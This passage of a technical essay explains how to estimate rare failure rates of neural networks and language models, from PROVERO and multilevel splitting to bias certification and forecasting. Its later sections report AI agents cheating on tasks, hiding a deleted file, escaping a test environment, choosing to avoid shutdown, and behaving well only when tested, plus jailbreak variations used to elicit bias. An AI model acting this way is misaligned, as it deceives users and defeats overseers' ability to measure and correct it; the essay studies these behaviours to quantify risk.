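Sampling can also easily match NPAQ's default guarantee, an estimate within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence, at the violation rates Baluta and colleagues found, which averaged between 10% and 39%. If a network misclassifies 10% of the images near a digit, a random sample of 100 will include 6 to 18 failures about 94% of the time, and any count in that range gives an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true rate. Enumeration can give such a guarantee even around an image with almost no violations, where sampling cannot.

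The trojan regions contain 2⁹⁶ images each, far too many to enumerate, but sampling would still have worked for the rates described earlier. The network whose rate fell to 0.19% would fail on about 50 of 26,500 random images, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 30%.

Formal counting becomes worthwhile at much lower failure rates. At a rate of one in a trillion, random testing takes about 50 trillion runs to find 50 failures, whereas NPAQ's running time hardly depends on the rate. Formal methods are also necessary when the user needs certainty, because no number of passed random tests proves that the rate is zero.

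### PROVERO

Baluta and colleagues designed PROVERO, their test of whether the rate is below a threshold θ, to need fewer samples when the true rate is far from θ. Its basic step uses one set of samples to decide between two hypotheses, v ≤ θ₁ and v > θ₂. The number of samples it needs is

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

The squared gap in the denominator makes it cheap to separate hypotheses that are far apart. With a threshold of 10% and a tolerance η of 0.1 percentage points, PROVERO proceeds as follows:

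1. It tests an interval that ends at the threshold, starting with 0% to 10%. If the share of failures in the sample is close enough to the lower end, it answers "yes" and stops.
2. It tests an interval that starts just above the threshold, from 10.1% to 100%. If the share is close enough to the upper end, it answers "no" and stops.
3. Otherwise it halves both intervals, moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and repeats the tests. Once both are as narrow as the tolerance, it runs a final test of 10% against 10.1%.

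The first two tests take about 150 and 40 samples, while the final one takes about 7.5 million. There can be about 19 tests, and each could give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides the permitted error probability δ equally among them. This adds little work because N depends on δ only through its logarithm.

For a true rate of 30%, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246 samples, compared with over 55 million for plain estimation. Their baseline uses more samples than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality would justify the same decision with about 9.2 million, but PROVERO still uses about 2,000 times fewer than that.

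PROVERO succeeded on five ImageNet classifiers with between 15 and 50 million hidden neurons, while the traditional verifier ERAN timed out on all five. For one of them, VGG16, PROVERO used about 658,000 samples on average, at roughly 0.003 seconds each. On 33 digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images once pixels could change by more than 0.05. PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of those cases, with an average running time of about 30 seconds per image. A "yes" from PROVERO still allows for a small share of violations, whereas a proof from ERAN rules them out.

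PROVERO's search for an easy test does not always save samples. In one digit experiment, the threshold was 0.01% and the tolerance was 0.1 percentage points, so no easy test below the threshold was possible. PROVERO used 80,424 samples on average. A tester could instead draw 10,600 inputs and answer "yes" if at most four fail. By exact calculation, this rule gives the same 99% guarantee.

The published guarantee also fails slightly at low thresholds. Baluta and colleagues use a form of the Chernoff bound that is valid only if the deviation is no larger than the rate itself, and PROVERO's widest tests exceed that limit. With both the threshold and the tolerance at 0.1%, the first test draws about 16 inputs, and a single failure produces a "no". A network that fails on exactly 0.1% of inputs therefore gets a wrong "no" about 1.6% of the time, more than the promised 1%. The error is on the safe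 side, because PROVERO rejects acceptable networks rather than accepting bad ones.

### Multilevel splitting

When failures are very rare, almost every random test passes and provides little information. Physicists developed multilevel splitting around 1950 to simulate particles passing through shielding. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks, using their function s(x) to score how close an input comes to violating the property. A score of 0 or more is a violation. For an image classifier, the score is the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one.

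The algorithm starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores becomes the first level, and about 10% of the region scores above it. The algorithm then copies the inputs it kept until it has 10,000 again. It moves each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would leave the region or fall below the level. The copies spread out over the part of the region above the level, and the algorithm again keeps the highest-scoring tenth.

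It repeats this until the level reaches 0, then multiplies the shares from all the stages. If five stages each keep 10% of their inputs, and 30% of the inputs in the last stage are violations, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million. The algorithm also returns the violating inputs.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Traditional verifiers had already shown that 172 of the properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and estimated a violation rate of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no counterexample for eight of the 172, so by the zero-failure rule their violation rates are probably below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting typically took three seconds per property, and plain sampling took three minutes.

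The method also ran on a photograph classifier with about two million parameters, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier while it trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1. Its violation rate for changes of 0.2 fell during training, but the rate for changes of 0.3 started to rise again after about 20 passes through the data.

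These estimates have no guarantee, because they are correct on average only if the inputs at each stage are independent random draws from the part of the region above the current level. In practice, each stage starts from a limited number of survivors and moves them a limited number of steps. If some violations lie in a small pocket surrounded by low scores and no early sample lands near it, later samples move towards higher scores elsewhere and never reach the pocket.

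Repeating the run may not reveal the error, because every run can miss the same pocket of counterexamples. Webb and colleagues found very little variation across 30 runs, but they could check the collision estimates accurately only for rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Below that, the evidence that the estimates are accurate is indirect. Any counterexample the algorithm finds is still genuine.

### A guarantee for splitting, with a condition

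Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, derived error probabilities for a variant called Last Particle. Last Particle keeps a few inputs, often two, and at each step replaces the lowest-scoring one with a copy of another. It then moves the copy at random while keeping its score above the removed input's score. If no violation appears within a fixed number of replacements, the algorithm certifies that the violation rate is below a critical rate chosen by the user.

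Each replacement shrinks the share of the region that scores above the current level. With n inputs, the natural logarithm of that share falls by 1/n on average. For a critical rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the logarithm is about −23, so two inputs need 46 replacements on average. The drops vary at random, so Tit and colleagues require 64 replacements to keep the chance of a false certificate below 1%. At 40 network runs per replacement, this takes 2,560 runs, whereas the zero-failure rule would require 46 billion at the same confidence.

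Last Particle requires each replacement to be an independent draw from the part of the region above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the method comes closer to meeting this condition as the number of random moves grows, but 40 moves may not be enough. In a test on 225 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a critical rate of 10⁻⁵⁰, Last Particle certified nine combinations for which ERAN's complete analysis had found the property violated. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

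Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical rate that was still too high, but that explanation is hard to believe. A box that fills less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of ACAS Xu's five-dimensional input region must be narrower than 10⁻¹⁰ of the region's width in at least one direction, which is usually finer than 32-bit numbers can represent. More likely, the violations filled a larger share of the region and the two moving inputs never reached them.

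Last Particle is still useful for finding rare failures quickly. On ImageNet, it assessed the classifier ResNet50 with a critical rate of 10⁻¹⁵ in about 34 seconds per image, using 1,537 runs on average. It certified 81 of 100 images for pixel changes of up to 0.02. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), by the same researchers, proposes a more efficient estimator that also uses the network's gradients. Moving towards violations faster should help, but a certificate from any such method depends on how well its samples cover the region.

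### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before they tested neural networks. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not absurd. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

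Testing can hardly show that a system's failure probability is extremely low. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Running one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

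Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. For someone with no other evidence, they calculate that the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without other evidence, a system that has run without failure for some time has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the tester must therefore first observe a billion. Other evidence can shorten the test only if it is very strong. After 1,000 hours of testing, a tester can expect even odds of a million failure-free hours only if they essentially believed in that figure before testing began.

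A neural network can run much faster than real time, which changes these numbers. Butler and Finelli's example system reads ten inputs a second, so its requirement allows one failure per 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs. Confirming this takes about 10¹⁵ tests by the zero-failure rule. One computer would need about seven months to run them at the speed of Webb and colleagues' plain sampling on their small collision network. Testing an ImageNet classifier at 0.003 seconds per input would take about 100,000 years.

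In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agree that simulation has made much longer tests feasible. They reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They argue that as tests get longer, the main doubts shift to whether the test equipment works and whether it recognises a wrong output. Part of the second problem doesn't arise for neural network properties, because a formula determines whether each output is a violation, though the formula itself may not describe safe behaviour.

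### What breaks the guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality and the zero-failure rule both assume independent samples. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 camera frames from each of ten drives. Frames from the same drive share their weather, road and lighting, so failures tend to occur together. If the correlation between failures on the same drive is only 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 999 × 0.1. The 10,000 frames then carry about as much information as 99 independent ones.

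Some networks carry information from one input to the next, and a controller's action affects its next input. In both cases, the tester should count whole runs, each from an independent starting point, instead of single outputs.

Stopping a test when the results look good also invalidates the usual bounds, because checking repeatedly gives the tester more chances to be misled. Some tools account for this with adaptive concentration bounds, which hold at every sample size at once. *PRoA* (2022) uses an approach inspired by these bounds to certify image classifiers against random transformations of their inputs. Choosing the best of many networks creates the same problem. If a tester computes a 95% bound for each of 100 networks, about five of the bounds may be wrong, and the lowest estimate is more likely than most to be due to luck. Dividing δ by 100 corrects this and requires only about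 twice as many samples.

After a network is retrained to fix a failure, the count of passed tests has to restart from zero, because retraining can introduce new failures. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, where a bad fix can make a program much less reliable.

The most serious assumption is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability measurement from one environment to another. When failures are rare, even a tiny mismatch can invalidate the result. Suppose three billion random tests pass, but one real input in a million is of a kind the tests never produce, such as the output of a damaged sensor. If the network fails on all of those inputs, its failure rate in use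 is about one in a million, a thousand times the bound of one in a billion. Three billion more tests from the same distribution would not reveal the problem.

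## Can the failures of a language model be measured in this way?

Random testing needs only a model's outputs, so anyone who can send prompts to a language model can estimate how often it fails, even if the weights are secret. There is little point in asking whether it ever fails. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that prompts are so varied that some will always produce a biased answer, so a certificate has to give a probability. But that probability depends on which prompts the tester draws and who judges the answers, and both choices are harder than they were for ACAS Xu.

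### Prompts, random answers and judges

Chaudhary and colleagues estimate that there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). Weighting them equally would be useless because nearly all of them are strings of unrelated tokens, much as nearly all of the 2⁹⁶ images in the trojan experiment were static. The tester must therefore choose a prompt distribution, for example by sampling past conversations, filling in a template at random or having another model write the prompts.

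The answers vary too. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. Unless the developer excludes unlikely tokens, every text is a possible answer to every prompt, so a property such as "never insults the user" fails everywhere. What matters is how likely a failure is. If p(x) is the probability that an answer to prompt x is a failure, the violation rate is the average of p(x) over the prompt distribution D:

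violation rate = E[p(x)], with x drawn from D

Sampling one answer to each of N independently drawn prompts is enough to estimate the average failure rate, with the same guarantees as for any other network. But the average doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A rate of 1% could mean that 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, so repeating a prompt changes nothing. It could also mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of failing each time it is asked, so a user who repeats any prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

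For small networks, a formula determines whether an output is a violation. For text, someone has to judge, and the judge is often another model. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share a of the acceptable answers and misses a share b of the failures. If the true rate is v, the measured rate is

m = (1 − b)v + a(1 − v)

If the true failure rate v is 0.1%, the false alarm rate a on acceptable answers is 2%, and the share b of failures missed is 20%, the measured rate is about 2.08%. More samples would narrow the confidence interval around 2.08%, not around 0.1%. A tester who has measured a and b on answers labelled by people can solve the equation for v, but when failures are rare, the result is very sensitive to small errors in a. In this example, using 1.9% for a instead of 2% would more than double the estimate of v.

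People are not perfectly consistent judges either. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) compares models' answers about a reference case with their answers about the same case when the patient's identity is changed. It reports a bias rate of 26% (95% confidence interval 20% to 31%), but also a statistically significant difference between graders. Different graders might well have produced a rate outside that interval.

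### Certificates from 50 samples

Chaudhary and colleagues built LLMCert-B, a tool that certifies a version of individual fairness for text. Each sample is a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention, and the judge looks for bias in the difference between the answers. They used 250 unfinished sentences about professions, each with a male and a female subject, and 48 stereotypes, each applied to Black and to white people.

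The tool turns each sentence into a distribution by placing the same random text in front of both versions. The researchers tried strings of 100 random tokens, and also random variations on known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For open models, they also added noise to the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model. The tool draws 50 of these opening texts for each sentence and computes a 95% confidence interval, which takes one or two minutes.

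It uses the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. If each of n independent samples fails with probability v, the chance of exactly k failures is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) vᵏ(1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples. After X failures, the upper limit is the value of v at which X or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which X or more would have a probability of 2.5%. Five failures in 50 samples give an interval of 3.3% to 21.8%.

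With no failures in 50 samples, the upper limit v on the failure rate solves (1 − v)⁵⁰ = 0.025, which gives 7.1%. A tester who wants only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error on that side and solve (1 − v)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives 5.8%. Either way, a model that passes all 50 tests could fail more than one time in 20. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker limit of 19%.

The table shows some of the results on professions, converted into rates of biased answers. The last two columns give the average lower and upper limits over the 250 sentences.

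| Model | No added text | One fixed jailbreak | Random tokens | Variations on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0–7% | 0–8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0–7% | 0–9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0–8% | 4–20% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.8% | 25.9% | 0–8% | 17–40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5% | 49.8% | 0–8% | 33–56% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 59.0% | 0–8% | 58–78% |

GPT-4's results are the best argument for testing a distribution of prompts instead of a fixed one. It gave biased answers to the fixed jailbreak only 0.1% of the time, but variations on jailbreaks produced bias often enough that even the average lower limit is 4%. The random-token column is much less informative, because a model that never failed would also get 0–7%. Reducing that upper limit to 1% would take about 370 samples per sentence without a failure. Chaudhary and colleagues justify stopping at 50 samples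 by showing that the bounds change little afterwards, but four times as many would roughly halve the width of an interval in the middle of the range.

The averaged limits are not a confidence interval for the average rate. The tool drew 50 samples for each of 250 sentences, or 12,500 for each model and distribution. If those samples were independent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average rate within about 1.2 percentage points of the observed share, with 95% confidence. Mistral's range of 58–78% is wide because each sentence had only 50 samples.

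All these figures depend on what the judge flags, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that the judge for the profession sentences agreed with people in only 76% of cases. It flagged almost nothing in the random-token test, so false alarms must have been rare there, but it could have missed biased answers. It also counts a refusal as unbiased, and Llama, Claude and, on the stereotypes, GPT-4 often got good results by declining to answer. Chaudhary and colleagues note that a neutral answer would be more useful.

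Because answers are random and sensitive to wording, two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the demographic group. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises earlier tests for implicitly attributing every difference to the group, and uses harmless paraphrases as a baseline. If rewording a prompt changes the answers as much as replacing "man" with "woman" does, the difference is poor evidence of bias. The judge for the profession sentences assesses how favourably a text describes its subject, which should exclude many irrelevant differences, but chance can still make one of two answers less favourable.

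Later work covers newer models and longer exchanges. *Lumos* (2025) lets users specify prompt distributions for several kinds of property, including counterfactual bias and multi-turn conversations. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found the least bias in GPT-5, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's test set contains only human-checked questions that had already scored highly for eliciting bias, so it is suitable for comparing models, but the results would overstate how often ordinary questions lead to biased answers.

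### Failures too rare to sample

A widely used model can fail many times a day even if its failure rate is tiny. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in ten million means 100 failures a day. A test of 1,000 queries would miss such a failure 99.99% of the time.

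By the zero-failure rule, showing that the failure rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million answers without a failure. A judge that wrongly flagged only one acceptable answer in 10,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms, and people would have to check them all.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output with far fewer runs. The experiments used small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top choice, so no judge was needed. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

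The true probabilities came from running each model on 2³² inputs, or about 4.3 billion, while each estimation method was given only 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The "true" values are themselves imprecise for very rare events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common and then corrects for it. If p is the original distribution, each input that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

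P(event) = E[ (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[event] ], with x drawn from q

Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one in a million prompts. A tester could put the word in half of the test prompts, and half the samples would then fail. If each failure had a weight of 0.000001/0.5, the average over all samples would be the true failure rate of one in a million.

A tester rarely knows which inputs matter, so the methods have to find out:

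- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** uses the model's gradient to estimate how much each token, at each position, raises the target's score on average. It makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws new inputs and updates its estimates. It treats positions separately, so it can miss effects that depend on a combination, such as two tokens being equal.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that the gradient suggests will raise the target's score. It can therefore concentrate on combinations of tokens.

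Importance sampling has to sample inputs that produce the event. If the proposal distribution q makes a group of these inputs very unlikely, most runs will miss that group and their estimates will be too low. Multilevel splitting can similarly miss a small pocket of violations.

The other two methods don't need the event to occur in any sample. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the list of numbers that the model computes just before it scores the possible tokens. It splits each list into two uncorrelated parts and assumes that the parts are independent, so it can combine any first part with any second part. This turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones, and the method computes what share of them would make the target the top choice. With 65,536 samples, there are about 4.3 billion combinations, which sorting makes quick to count. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap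 between the target's score and the highest score.

Both kinds of importance sampling were more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Gaussian Logit Difference was the least accurate of the four methods, and barely better than guessing the same probability for every target. Token-by-token importance sampling did best on the smaller models and random-walk importance sampling on the larger ones, perhaps because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. The accuracy measure penalises an estimate that is ten times too low (6.7 points) much more than one that is ten times too high (1.4 points), which is sensible for safety.

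These results probably overstate how well all four methods work. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A tester studying a failure too rare to sample would have no true probabilities with which to fit the formula. The experiments also cover only one-token outputs from models that always choose the most likely token, whereas the failures that matter usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

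Wu and Hilton still consider methods like Quadratic Logit Decomposition worth developing, because a failure's probability can be easy to estimate even when finding the failure is infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but if we treat the output as random, the probability of getting the chosen one is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

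### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues work with full-sized models and use information that a pass-or-fail test discards. Two prompts may both pass, although one has a failure probability of one in 100 and the other of one in a billion. The elicitation probability of a prompt x, written p(x), is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues measure p(x) for a small set of prompts and forecast how high it will be for the worst prompts in a much larger set.

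Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst has an elicitation probability of roughly Q(1,000). The method assumes that the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold:

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues estimate C and k by fitting a straight line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

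For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold step. That gives an exponent of about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000, or failure probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. Even if no prompt in the original test was likely to fail, a large deployment would include some that fail much more often.

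The main experiments measured whether models would give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to make each forecast. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10. The alternative method assumes that the logarithms of all the elicitation probabilities follow a log-normal curve, instead of fitting only the highest ones.

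| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, so its errors are more often on the cautious side.

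Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which takes a single run of the model. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether a relevant keyword appeared anywhere in each answer. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed one half.

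The method also worked for ordinary use, where no one was trying to cause harm. The prompts were 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different roles and personalities, and the failures were the model's choices to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the share of instructions that led to such a choice were off by about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal curve. The questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model may act differently without a list of options.

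Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets at most 1,000 times as large as the original test, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. They say forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. In one of their experiments, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they forecast further.

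A more basic limit is that the ten worst test prompts have to resemble the worst prompts in use. If a model fails only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, the failure may not show up in the elicitation probabilities of prompts without it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it.

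### Published failure rates

Most published failure rates come from simpler tests with a fixed set of tasks. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and did not report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table also includes rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

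| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scores are violation rates under a distribution that gives each of the 25 scenarios equal weight. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance in a few runs, so it is good evidence of how these models differ on these tasks. The scores are weaker evidence of how often a model will cheat for a particular customer. GPT-6.2 Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating in a fifth of its tasks.

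Running the same scenarios more times would not solve this, because generalising to other tasks requires testing more tasks. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all tasks, and a model never cheated in any of them, up to 11% of tasks could still lead it to cheat, at 95% confidence. The scenarios are not a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them, and no confidence interval accounts for that.

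The average also doesn't reflect how serious each failure is. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. That incident would count the same as a trivial shortcut in a simple failure rate.

Studies can report different cheating rates because they use different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The same cheating can therefore be reported as 15.4% of all attempts or 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts.

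The prompt also affects how often models cheat. Kouremetis found that warnings against cheating lowered the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A rate measured without such warnings is therefore a poor guide to deployments that include them, and vice versa.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse measure the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra and chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. Similarly, in Gray Swan's public competitions, only 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, but 26% of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

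A stricter test counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds every time, across repeated runs and rewordings. This can help show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or scattered across many. A model that succeeds on 97% of single attempts would pass 97% of tasks five times in a row if it always failed on the same 3%, but only about 86% if every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failure. The result applies only to the chosen tasks and rewordings.

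Some lists of failures do not give a failure rate because they leave out how many tasks the agents performed. For example, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation group METR, collects 44 counterexamples in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involved both deception and agents exceeding their authority.

### Models that recognise a test

All these estimates assume that a model treats a test prompt like any other. If it can tell that it is being tested and behaves better, the measured rate describes only its behaviour under test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model can recognise an unfamiliar test from other clues, such as an artificial setting.

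Wu and Hilton discuss the extreme case of a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. They suggest estimating its failure probability under a distribution broad enough to include every input it might receive in use, even if each is very unlikely. If some prompts are up to a million times as likely in use as under the broad distribution, showing that the failure rate in use is at most 1% would require showing that the rate under the broad distribution is at most one in 100 million.

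Random testing would need about 300 million passes to show that, and importance sampling would have to find the inputs the model treats as real. Methods that estimate a probability without finding a failure would be more useful here, but so far they have been less accurate, even on models with four layers. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of failure would have to be so strict that a well-behaved model could never meet it by accident, or harmless mistakes would dominate the estimate.

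Developers can measure failures in real use, where there is no artificial test for the model to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries and updating the forecast as more arrive, which also reduces the mismatch between test queries and real ones. But developers cannot use past traffic to detect a failure that depends on something new to the model, such as a later date or access to a new tool.
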